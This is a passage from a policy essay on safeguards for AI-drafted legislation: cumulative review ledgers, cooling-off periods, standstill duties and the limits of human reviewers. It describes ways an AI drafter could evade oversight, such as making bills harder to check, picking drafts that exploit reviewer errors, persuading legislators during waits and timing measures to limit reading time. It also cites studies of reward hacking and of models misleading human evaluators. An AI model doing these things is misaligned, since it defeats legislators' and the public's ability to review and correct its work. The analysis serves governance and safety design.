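Anthropic has started to publish figures on its own automation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to track: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a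 quarter of work* (2026) gives the starting point as 1 percent in March, which would make the rise slightly faster.

A body that reviewed this figure every February would have recorded less than 1 percent in 2026, and its next review would have come six months after the figure reached 26 percent. The ledger therefore has to be kept up to date all year, and a review should start whenever the figure crosses the threshold. An AI company is an extreme case, since few organisations have more access to AI or more reason to use it. A government department would probably change more slowly, but a single decision to adopt a new system could move its figures just as far.

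The estimate also depends heavily on definitions. Reuters reports that in August Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research work and was not fully autonomous in any of it. Two months earlier, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had publicised another measure. All four measures can be accurate, yet if someone had set a threshold of 50 percent, Anthropic would have been well past it by two of them, about halfway there by the 26 percent figure and nowhere near it by the measure of full autonomy. The 26 percent figure depends on what it means to "lead" a piece of work, which Anthropic used its own models to rate. Slightly different instructions to the models might have produced quite a different number.

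METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined Anthropic from the inside, and its experience shows how much an outside rater depends on the organisation under review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, and a vendor of an AI drafting system might make the same argument about trade secrets. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is a useful minimum for any reviewer of a government ledger.

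More access doesn't always settle whether a threshold has been crossed either. The nonprofit Globaia summarises METR's main estimate as progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. If the threshold were a doubling, nobody could say whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) leaves similar doubt about a real threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

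The law should specify in advance what happens in such a case. If the proposer can carry on until someone proves that it has crossed the line, it benefits from uncertainty, and a capable proposer can create more. It would be safer to begin the review as soon as an independent rater finds it plausible that the proposer has crossed the line. That will produce some unnecessary reviews, but an unnecessary vote does much less harm than forty missed ones.

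### Cumulative review in environmental law

Environmental law has dealt with the cumulative effect of small decisions for decades. In 1982, the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment, noting that nearly half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts had disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Landowners and officials had made hundreds of separate decisions about small tracts without anyone deciding whether to keep the marshes.

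Since 1995, Canada has required developers who need federal approval to assess cumulative effects. In 2006 Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig reviewed the practice and called it impotent. They thought it fell so far short of its promise that continuing the same way did more harm than good. Each developer assessed its own project, mainly to get it approved, and hardly anyone knew how much disturbance an ecosystem could take. A single project nearly always looks small beside everything already there. Duinker and Greig wanted regional assessments covering many projects together. Their criticism applies directly to a system in which an AI proposer writes the cumulative assessment for each of its own drafts.

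*Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021) is an example of a review that had consequences. The Blueberry River First Nations had joined a treaty in 1900 that promised they could continue to hunt, fish and trap. Over the following century, the province approved wells, roads, pipelines and logging one permit at a time, until about 85 percent of the area at issue lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. The province's Supreme Court ruled that British Columbia had broken the treaty because the permits together, though no single one alone, had left the Blueberry River people unable to exercise their rights meaningfully. The court barred the province from authorising more activity that would add to the breach, and gave the two sides six months to negotiate before the order took effect. A 2023 agreement limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year.

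The treaty gave the court a baseline that no developer or minister could move, which was probably decisive. But such a remedy can come late. The First Nations sued in 2015, after most of the damage was done, and had to gather much of the evidence themselves because the province had no adequate system for tracking the total damage. The annual limit is a better model for AI-drafted policy than the lawsuit because every project, however small, counts against the same 750 hectares.

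American law has moved the other way. From 1978, federal regulations required agencies to consider cumulative effects, defined to include the effects of actions that were minor individually but significant together. One administration removed that definition in 2020, another restored it in 2022, and the White House withdrew the regulations in early 2025. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had rejected the roughly 3,600-page environmental review, partly because it did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the agency did not have to assess the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer to agencies on how far a review should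 reach.

The court's position is understandable, because a review that covers every consequence of every connected project has no natural end, and opponents can use it to delay almost anything. But if each agency may review only its own project, nobody is responsible for the total effect. A standing ledger avoids part of this problem, because the office that keeps it works out the total once and then adds a single entry for each new measure. The ledger would last longer if a statute set the baseline and the duty to review, since the American definition was in regulations that each administration could rewrite.

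Reviewers of AI-drafted policy should find it easier to list the measures than to assess their combined effect. A new law is a dated public text, whereas many of the small changes that destroyed the marshes probably left little record. But reviewers can't see a legislature's loss of influence directly, as environmental reviewers can see a cleared forest from the air.

### When only AI can read the whole ledger

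The list may still be too long for people to review. Reuters reports that Anthropic's internal agents faced more than a billion screening decisions in August 2026, of which about one in 47,000 led to a block. Only software can check that many actions in a month, and reviewing even the more than 21,000 blocked ones would take a large staff. A government's ledger could reach a similar size if it included every adjustment that AI agents make under AI-drafted rules.

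AI can read such a ledger, but it may miss breaches when it checks several thresholds at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to judge whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, presenting the rule either alone or within a longer set. The models were more lenient when the rule was part of a set, and became less consistent as the set grew. One model decided that a reply recommending melatonin for a 10-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the same reply against the full set. Asking the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. The experiment tested one reply against many rules, whereas a cumulative review tests many measures against a few thresholds, so the leniency may not fully carry over.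 As a precaution, the office could ask its AI reviewer about one threshold at a time.

People can check part of the ledger by sampling. Suppose it has 10,000 entries and 200 of them understate a measure's effect. An auditor who examines 150 entries at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling works well against widespread carelessness, but if a drafter puts all the understatement into three important entries, the auditor's chance of finding one drops below 5 percent.

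Comparing the ledger's total with an independent measurement is therefore safer. Suppose each measure cuts people's unaided capacity by 2 percent, but the drafter records 1 percent every time. The ledger's total falls below 80 percent only at the twenty-third measure, when the true figure is 63 percent. A drill would reveal this 16-point gap even to people who hadn't read any of the entries. They wouldn't know which entries were wrong, but they could stop new measures while auditors or independent AI reviewers looked for the cause.

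This depends on having people who can still run a drill and recognise a bad result. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that the human capacity to contest decisions declines with disuse, so procedures for contesting them are weakest when people need them most. In Sahoo's simulation, such safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a level of capacity below which recovery isn't feasible, and are not a forecast. The mechanism is still a plausible threat to a review office that leaves all the reading to AI.

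Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that deal with long-term problems. A review office would need similar protection, because in most years it will report that nothing has crossed a threshold, and cutting it will look like an easy way to save money. The ledger should also record cuts to the office's staff.

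## Cooling-off periods before a measure takes effect

A ledger can't protect people from a new measure that takes effect before reviewers have read it. If the review office needs three weeks to assess the flood bill and the legislature votes after three days, the office can only record any harm the bill does. A cooling-off period gives the office time to finish its assessment before the bill takes effect.

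### Waiting before the vote and after it

Suppose the flood bill identifies flooded homes by postcode and misses a village that shares its postcode with a dry valley. A drafter can fix this before the vote by changing one line, but afterwards the legislature has to pass a second law. The best time to look for mistakes is therefore before the vote. A waiting period at that stage also gives opponents time to find each other and agree on what they want changed.

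More people read a bill once it is about to bind them, so the villagers might notice the postcode only after the vote. A wait after the vote also gives people time to prepare, but it protects them from a bad measure only if somebody can still stop it. In Switzerland, opponents of a new federal law have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, which force a national vote, and the law normally can't take effect in the meantime.

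Either kind of wait can let urgency fade, sometimes very quickly. On a Sunday in June 2022, voters at Solend, a cryptocurrency lending service, approved emergency powers to take over the account of one very large customer. A day later they cancelled the powers, with 99.8 percent in favour, and extended the time for future votes to one day (Knight and Nelson, 2022, *Solana DeFi platform votes to reverse 'emergency powers'*). Public criticism may have done more than calm reflection to change the result, but a wait also gives critics the time they need to respond.

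### What a standstill has to forbid

Neither waiting period works if implementation starts early, because refusing the measure then gets harder every day, as it did for the city that moved its benefit records before the council voted. A standstill duty has to keep the outcome of a refusal from getting worse during the wait.

The duty should therefore stop the relief agency from signing contracts it can't cancel for free, deleting or converting records, reassigning the people who run the current system, or switching on the new system, even as a pilot. The agency could still do work that leaves nothing to undo, such as writing a manual or testing software on copied data.

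Under European Union law, a member state must notify the European Commission of a draft technical rule and then observe a standstill of at least three months before adopting it. Italy once passed a law on olive oil labels during this standstill. A buyer then refused to pay Unilever for a delivery because the labels broke the new law. In 2000, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Italian court must not apply that law to the dispute. This is a good sanction because a government gains little by rushing out a rule that nobody can enforce.

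A proposer can also influence events without formally starting anything. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million, partly for interfering in the business of a Portuguese company before the Commission had cleared the takeover. The courts later reduced the fine slightly. An AI system that both drafted the flood bill and advised the relief agency could do something similar by advising the agency to leave its caseworker vacancies unfilled during the wait. The standstill should cover such advice.

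A standstill cannot prevent some reactions. Caseworkers who read the bill may start looking for other jobs, although the agency could pay them to stay until the vote. A landowner who learns that a wood will be protected in 60 days can fell it before then. For measures like that, the wait should come before the vote or be very short.

### How long it takes to find a fault

Suppose a bill contains one hidden fault, and reviewers find it at a constant rate of λ a day. With λ = 0.1, they have roughly a one in ten chance of finding it on any given day and take ten days on average. The chance that they have found it after d days is 1 − e^(−λd).

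| Length of wait | Fault found, λ = 0.1 | Fault found, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 26% | 3% |
| 7 days | 50% | 7% |
| 30 days | 95% | 26% |
| 300 days | Almost 100% | 95% |

If reviewers find a given fault in a draft at a constant rate of λ per day, they need about 3/λ days to be 95 percent sure of finding it. If the text becomes ten times harder to check, the cooling-off period has to be ten times longer. A drafter could make the text that much harder to check by adding cross-references and exceptions, without breaking any rule about the length of the period.

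The model's most doubtful assumption is that reviewers can find the fault at all. If they could recognise only 60 percent of the faults a drafter might hide, the chance of finding it would be 0.6 × (1 − e^(−λd)), which never exceeds 60 percent however long the wait. The model also assumes that the text stays the same, that somebody acts on what reviewers find, and that reviewers search steadily, although many will put the bill aside until the last two days. Independent teams help because their rates add up. Ten teams with a λ of 0.01 each are as good as one with 0.1, unless they all rely on the same summary.

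Waiting also delays a measure's benefits. Suppose each day of delay costs $1 million in late relief, and the expected loss from a hidden fault (the chance that the bill contains one multiplied by the harm it would do) is $100 million. Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than $1 million, or 100 × λ × e^(−λd) > 1, where λ is the daily rate at which reviewers find the fault and d is the number of days already waited. With λ = 0.1, the best wait is 23 days. With λ = 0.02 it rises to 35 days, but with λ = 0.01 it drops to zero, because the first day of searching saves no more than it costs.

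So a harder text justifies a longer wait only up to a point. Beyond that point, legislators would do better to refuse the bill, demand one that is easier to check, or find tools that raise λ. A fixed waiting period of, say, 30 days would be roughly right for some bills and useless for the most difficult ones.

### California's 72-hour rule

In November 2016, California voters passed Proposition 54, which requires a bill's final version to be in print and online for 72 hours before the legislature passes it. It targeted amendments made in the last hours of a session. California Globe quotes its stated purpose of giving the public and their representatives time to evaluate the final text.

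Two senators judged the rule differently after its first year, according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *What a difference three days makes*. Jim Beall said it helped win enough votes for a complicated package of housing bills because sponsors had to explain the bills sooner and colleagues could be confident that nobody had slipped in a last-minute change. Kevin de León, who led the Senate, blamed the rule for the failure of an energy bill, saying it left less time to negotiate.

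Neither senator described anyone finding a fault during the three days. Beall's colleagues seem to have valued the frozen text at least as much as the extra reading time, which is some support for a short wait. If λ is 0.1, the chance of finding a hidden fault in three days is only 26 percent, but three days is plenty of time to check that the bill is still the one the sponsors explained.

Mindy Romero of the University of California, Davis, told CapRadio (2017) that the rule should also apply when a bill passes its first chamber. According to Capitol Weekly, the Assembly's rules apply it only to Senate bills that the Assembly has amended, and not to resolutions or constitutional amendments. An AI drafter with access to these rules could choose the type of measure and the chamber that gave people the least time to read.

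Deadlines also shape when legislators publish. Micheli (2019), in *A Look at the 72-Hours in Print Rule in the 2019 Session*, counted sixteen bills that legislators amended on the last day the 72-hour rule allowed. The 72 hours can start before legislators adopt the amendment. Micheli (2025), in *How Is a Bill 'In Print' When It Will Be Amended*, describes a 2022 case where the amended text went online on August 27, two days before the Assembly adopted the amendment. August 27 was a Saturday, so much of the reading time fell on a weekend. Counting only working days would be an easy improvement.

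### Why buyers rarely cancel

Many American laws let people cancel certain purchases within three days. Lawmakers wanted to protect buyers from pushy door-to-door sellers and expected people to reconsider once the seller had left. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that must offer this right. Of the 155 that said they gave buyers written notice of it, 35 percent reported that nobody ever cancelled within three days, and nearly three quarters reported that at most 2 percent of buyers did.

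Most of these businesses were home improvement contractors, and only about a tenth of those the researchers called agreed to answer. Those that answered might also have forgotten some cancellations. But an earlier survey, which questioned more than 1,400 consumers in 1981, had a similar result. None of those who had bought something covered by the federal rule reported using it to cancel. Few were unhappy with their purchase, but about 82 percent didn't receive the goods until after the three days were over, so they had to decide whether to cancel before seeing what they had bought. A wait after a vote has the same weakness if people can see the law's effects only once it is in force.

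How people learn of the right to cancel also matters. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53 percent said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Sellers who talk about cancellation may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a notice on an official website will do little to alert the people a bill affects.

The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. In an interview with Marketplace (2024), Sovern said that sellers might be offering better deals because buyers could cancel, or the right might be doing no good. A parliament's record of never rejecting a statutory instrument is ambiguous in the same way. Still, more than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right had cost them little or nothing.

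The default seems to matter more than the length of the wait. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that buyers didn't change their minds during the wait, even when the alternative was better. Around 30 percent responded, but only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. For AI-drafted policy, this suggests that a wait should end with another vote rather than a right to object that people have to remember to use.

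### Second votes after an election

Some constitutions already require a delay and a second vote for amendments. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice in the same words, with a general election in between. Several American states require two successive legislatures to approve one. If the new legislature takes no action, the amendment fails.

In March 2004, Massachusetts legislators voted 105 to 92 for an amendment that would have banned same-sex marriage and created civil unions. The next legislature rejected it in September 2005 by 157 to 39. Between the two votes, in May 2004, same-sex couples had begun marrying under a court ruling, and some former supporters of the amendment said they had seen no harm. Others voted no because they were holding out for a ban without civil unions.

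Thousands of couples had married by the second vote, so a ban would have been harder to impose than in 2004. Supporters of the ban could fairly say that the facts had changed while they waited. A court caused the change in Massachusetts, but an AI proposer allowed to run a large pilot between two votes could produce a similar shift in its own favour.

An election is also an imprecise way to consult people about one amendment, because most voters choose candidates for other reasons. A wait of a year or more would be far too long for flood relief, but it makes sense for the few measures that would be very hard to reverse, such as giving an AI drafting system a permanent role in making law.

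### When approved proposals run as code

Blockchain organisations are a harsher test because software often carries out their decisions without an official's involvement. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people who hold tokens vote on how to manage shared money and on changes to the programs that control it. In many DAOs, an approved proposal is a program that anyone can run.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 large DAOs, 24 of which vote on the blockchain. Nine of those 24 carry out a proposal as soon as it passes. The others wait between one and three days, which gives users who dislike the result time to withdraw their money. Citizens can't escape a new law in three days, so they would need a longer delay and a way to object.

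In April 2022, an attacker took over Beanstalk, a digital currency project, and caused losses of about $182 million. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacker had presented their proposal as a donation to Ukraine. Beanstalk's emergency procedure included a 24-hour wait, but according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the attacker borrowed the decisive votes only after the wait had ended, and used them at once. Nobody could therefore see a majority for the proposal during the wait. A further wait between the vote and its execution would have given people a chance to react.

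In May 2023, voters governing Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments, approved an attacker's proposal that looked much like one they had accepted before. The attacker then replaced its code. Careful readers might have spotted the feature that made the swap possible, but they could not have reviewed the replacement. A cooling-off period therefore has to apply to a fixed text, and any change should restart the period. An AI-drafted law could have the same defect without any hacking if it required a relief agency to apply "the current eligibility criteria" of an AI system, because the system's vendor could rewrite the criteria after the vote.

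Fixing the text and allowing a full week for review doesn't help if nobody reviews it (λ = 0 in the detection model). Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attack in 2023 on Synthetify, a largely inactive DAO. The attacker made more than 20 trivial proposals over two months to test whether anyone would notice, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a harmful change in another proposal, which passed without opposition after its seven-day voting period.

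Opponents of a takeover at Indexed Finance were more alert. In November 2023, one of its founders called on users to vote against a hostile proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Six days later, a different attacker returned with more votes. The community's only remaining threat was to lock everyone out of the funds permanently, and the attacker settled for about $10,000. Opponents had time to organise against the first attempt, but the second attacker, who had more money, also had time to learn from it.

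### A delay that grows with objections

Lido, a service through which people earn rewards on the cryptocurrency ether, has tried a delay that lengthens as opposition grows. Holders of one token vote on Lido's rules, while the customers whose ether is at stake hold another. Under Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, customers can object to a decision by locking up their tokens. The delay starts to grow once they lock up 1 percent of all customers' holdings. At 10 percent, nothing can go ahead until the objectors have withdrawn their money. According to Lido's user guide, the normal wait is three days and the extended one runs from 5 to 45 days.

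Extending the wait only when someone objects means that a routine change waits three days and a contested one waits for weeks. The EU's standstill for technical rules works similarly, usually growing from three months to six if the Commission or another member state sends a detailed objection. Neither arrangement helps with a fault that nobody has noticed, since people have to see some problem before they can object.

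Lido activated the mechanism in July 2025. The final vote drew almost no opposition, but The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025) noted that turnout only narrowly met the minimum. On July 13, an outside researcher reported a fault in the mechanism. Lido's *DG weakness reported through Immunefi* explains that someone could have used it to keep objectors from collecting the money they were trying to withdraw. Nobody exploited the fault, and a fix went live on September 12. Several firms had reviewed the code before launch and mathematically verified parts of it, but they missed the fault, which the researcher found within about two weeks of launch.

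Reviewers may now be getting faster. Lido's *Batched Immunefi-reported Weakness Disclosure* (2026) describes three faults that researchers found elsewhere in Lido's software in the first three weeks of March 2026, and partly credits AI-assisted auditing. That would mean a higher λ, though nobody knows how many faults remain. Voters approved all the repairs in April. One took effect immediately, but two had to wait out the objection period. A delay that protects people from bad changes also holds up repairs. Lido had already paused deposits to one affected service while it prepared the fix.

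A seven-member emergency committee can still switch off the whole mechanism if five members agree, so customers are relying on the committee as well as the code. This power was due to end in June 2026, but Lido's contributors proposed keeping it for another year because AI tools were finding faults faster. All seven members agreed to stay on.

It is less clear whether the longer delay restrains Lido's voters. Lido's *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report* credits the mechanism with reducing risk for customers but gives no example of customers using it to delay a decision. The prospect of objections may have deterred contentious proposals, or customers may have had little to object to. Objecting also takes a great deal of money, since 1 percent of the holdings was worth roughly $250 million at the end of 2025. A legislature that copied the idea should count signatures or members instead of holdings.

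### Who makes better use of the time

The proposer can also use the wait to win votes. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators support the flood bill on the day of publication, and the AI system that wrote it persuades one more every two days. The bill has 51 votes after 12 days. By then, reviewers with a λ of 0.1 have a 70 percent chance of having found the hidden fault, but reviewers with a λ of 0.01 have only an 11 percent chance. When the fault is that hard to find, the wait will probably give the bill a majority before reviewers find it.

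AI systems are already persuasive enough to make this a serious concern. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Roughly two-fifths of the effect on people's opinions remained a month later. The participants had agreed to the conversations, and a legislator with experienced staff may be harder to persuade. But an AI drafter could talk to every legislator every day, and to their voters as well.

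Reviewers have an important advantage because faults can be much easier to confirm than to find. It may take weeks to notice that the flood bill leaves out a village, but anyone can then check the map in a minute. A demonstrated fault also stays in the text until somebody corrects it, even after the effect of persuasion has faded.

A legislature could build on this by stopping the drafting system from campaigning during the wait. The system would still answer written questions, and everyone would see the same answers. If opinions faded as they did in the British experiment, a month without campaigning would remove more than half the effect of the system's earlier persuasion. In that month, reviewers with a λ of 0.1 would have a 95 percent chance of finding the fault. But the rule could bind only the government's own system. A company that stood to win the claims contract could use another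 AI system to lobby for the bill, and banning that would restrict ordinary political speech.

Repeated proposals can also wear reviewers down. In 2024 a group of token holders made three similar proposals to take money from Compound, a lending DAO. Pahari and colleagues found that each proposal drew fewer opposing votes than the one before. Opponents had won twice and probably expected to win again, but 82 percent of the votes for the third proposal arrived in the last 34 minutes, and it passed narrowly. Some DAOs prevent such last-minute surges by extending the vote when support arrives late. On the final day of a vote, Lido accepts only votes against the proposal.

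An AI system could rewrite a defeated bill overnight, so a legislature also needs a wait between attempts. It might refuse to consider a similar bill for six months unless a fifth of its members asked to consider it sooner. The proposer should not decide what counts as similar, since it could reword the old bill to look new.

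## When the reviewers are less capable than the proposer

A waiting period helps reviewers who would recognise a fault if they saw it. Suppose instead that an AI system drafts a flood insurance reform whose effects depend on how thousands of insurers, builders and banks react to it and to each other. The text has no errors or hidden clauses, but nobody in the legislature or its offices can work out what the reform would do.

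### What the safeguards need people to know

Members could vote separately on the reform's twelve parts, but they wouldn't know which ones they wanted. The agency in charge could not price an exit plan without knowing which insurers would have closed by then. The office that keeps the cumulative ledger would have no figure to enter. Even a long cooling-off period would achieve little.

Some safeguards limit harm even when nobody understands its cause. A three-year sunset clause prevents a harmful policy from continuing past three years without a new decision. It works as long as people can tell that they are worse off, as homeowners can when their premiums double, even if they don't know why. A rollback drill shows whether the old insurance scheme still works, whatever the new one does. Limits on something countable also work, since officials in British Columbia can subtract an oil project's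 hectares from the annual limit of 750 without understanding its geology. The legislature could also try the reform in ten districts drawn by lot, then compare premiums and payouts there with those elsewhere.

All of these miss a harm that nobody measures or that takes decades to appear. Itemized votes and cooling-off periods lose more of their value, though not all of it. Members can still vote separately on a clause that openly gives an agency new powers, and during a cooling-off period an outside specialist may come forward who understands what the legislature's staff could not.

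### How choosing among drafts selects reviewers' errors

Reviewers usually understand only part of a draft and misjudge it somewhat. Suppose their rating equals the draft's true merit plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the proposer writes a single draft, the error is as likely to hurt it as to help it. But if the proposer writes N equally good drafts and submits the one that reviewers rate highest, it has picked the draft with the most favourable error.

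| Drafts tried (N) | How much reviewers overrate the winner, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even to reviewers who are right on average about every option. The figure for three drafts is from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, and the figures for 10,000 and a million drafts are from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014).

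When drafts differ in merit, trying many of them also finds better ones. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, if each is better than the next by σ, the overrating falls from 0.85σ to 0.54σ and the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time instead of a third. With many drafts whose merit varies as much as the reviewers' errors do, about half of the winner's apparent lead over an average draft is real, and the rest is reviewer error.

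The effect is most dangerous for a measure that the ratifier ought to refuse. Suppose a measure is worth −3 to a ratifier who approves anything that seems worth more than zero, and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single version has about a 1 in 740 chance of passing. If the proposer can search 1,000 versions, the chance that at least one looks acceptable is 74 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Rewordings of one bill share most of their errors, so the real figure would be lower.

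The proposer also has to know the ratings before it submits anything. An AI system could estimate them from members' past votes and speeches. If its predictions of the reviewers' errors correlated at 0.5 with the actual errors, the overrating of the draft it picked from 1,000 equally good ones would halve to 1.6σ.

None of this requires intent to deceive, and the proposer doesn't need to know why one draft did better than the others. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related point with language models that sometimes gave a false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability. A step outside the model's ranking picked the answer, so the false output was not evidence that the model preferred to mislead.

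Training can build the same selection into the drafter. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) saw approval rise in much smaller models without a detectable gain in accuracy. The better judges accepted fewer of the wrong answers.

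People have the same weakness as these judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. A legislature that chose whichever of two drafting systems wrote more convincing drafts could easily end up with the worse one.

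Smith and Winkler recommend marking down the winning rating, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. The right discount depends on how many drafts the proposer tried, so the proposer should have to disclose that number. The number of failed drafts matters too. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates how often an answer that passes an imperfect checker is wrong. Suppose the checker passes every good answer and 5 percent of bad ones. If half of a model's attempts are good, about 5 percent of the answers that pass are bad. If only one attempt in a hundred is good, that share rises to 83 percent. A draft that reached the legislature after hundreds of failed versions therefore deserves much more suspicion than one that passed on the first try.

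Disclosure works less well for selection that happened in training, because there may be no meaningful count of drafts to disclose. Better reviewing helps in both cases. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 roughly doubles the overrating, so reviewers who halved σ would cancel out that increase. But the proposer can raise σ again by writing a bill that is harder to understand.

### Teaching the people who approve

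John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed making the AI partly responsible for ensuring that people understand what they approve. In a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he suggested that AI systems should ask for human approval before any consequential action, and that the person should have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "Okay". The AI might have to teach them the background first, and perhaps quiz them. Schulman calls this a leash, though the model itself would enforce it.

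He argued that developers could start now, because an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password also protects its user from fraud. For legislation, a quiz would at least interrupt the kind of routine clicking that led most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers to approve a dangerous command.

Schulman described the idea as deeply flawed. He said people will press to drop the requirement because it slows everything down. Someone also has to define a consequential action, and his examples were large transactions and firing a person. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do, and people would then lose many of AI's benefits. He compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

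If the definition is based on size, a proposer can avoid the limit by splitting a large change into small steps, so the limit should apply to the running total. Teaching also takes time. If a legislator needed three hours to learn about each measure, 600 new measures a year would take 1,800 hours, which is nearly a full working year and leaves almost no time for debate. The duty to teach is practical only if it applies to just the most important measures or limits the number of measures.

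A bigger problem is that a quiz tests whether people have understood the explanation, and the explanation may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 with the help of a single AI adviser, which argued for a true or a false answer at random. In 140 sessions, the person started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and only 49 percent of these people were still right at the end. In 83 sessions, the adviser was right and the person wrong, and 75 percent changed to the correct answer, so the truth had some advantage. Most of the people who abandoned a correct answer could probably have passed a quiz on what the adviser had told them.

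Schulman's AI would be trying to inform, whereas the experiment's adviser was told to persuade. An AI rewarded for winning approval would fall somewhere in between. Someone other than the proposer should therefore write the quiz and include questions about what the explanation left out, such as who would pay more under the insurance reform. Legislators could also write down what they expect the measure to do in its first year. If their predictions turn out badly wrong, they didn't learn what they needed to know from the explanation, even if they did well on the quiz.

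### Refusing what nobody can explain

A stricter rule would reject any measure that the proposer can't explain well enough for voters to understand how it works. A vote adds little protection when voters don't understand the measure, and a proposer that has searched through many drafts has made a bad outcome for them more likely. The rule would also give the proposer a reason to write simpler measures.

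Some of the rejected measures would have been good. Suppose a legislature receives 100 drafts a year and can't follow 30 of them. If 24 of the 30 would each bring a benefit of 2 and the other six would each do harm of 5, refusing all 30 gives up 48 in benefits to avoid 30 in harm. If the six would each do harm of 10, refusing avoids 60 in harm, which is more than the benefits lost. Legislators can't tell which case they are in without understanding the drafts. The case for refusal is therefore strongest where the worst outcome is severe and permanent.

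Doctors have long used treatments they can't fully explain. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics work. Patients accept them because doctors can see within minutes whether they work, and have seen them work millions of times. A legislature could similarly accept a measure that it can't explain but can easily test, such as a new way of scheduling flood inspections. It should reject a measure that it can neither explain nor test.

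Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that US agencies should not use an AI's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can check an AI's conclusion that a rule fits the decision in one court case, but would struggle to check that it fits all the relevant precedents. Ascher also wants agencies to use AI no faster than human reviewers can check its work. That could sacrifice much of the benefit of using AI, because its advantage is greatest on tasks that people can't do or check quickly.

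Refusal also rewards measures that merely sound simple. If legislators would reject a complicated but accurate account of the insurance reform, the drafter may offer a short and misleading one. The rule therefore works only if someone other than the drafter checks whether the explanation is true.

### Legal duties to reason

American law may already forbid officials from simply signing what an AI has written. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Agencies have to examine the relevant data, consider significant public comments and explain their choice. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that courts could plausibly read these duties as requiring real human involvement.

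Ascher and Lewis's test case is a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second per public comment. They argue that an agency that worked like this would have abdicated its duty to deliberate. It would also have to explain how it chose the model, instructed it and checked the results, as agencies already do when they rely on mathematical models. A federal appeals court insisted that when agencies use such models, "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer."

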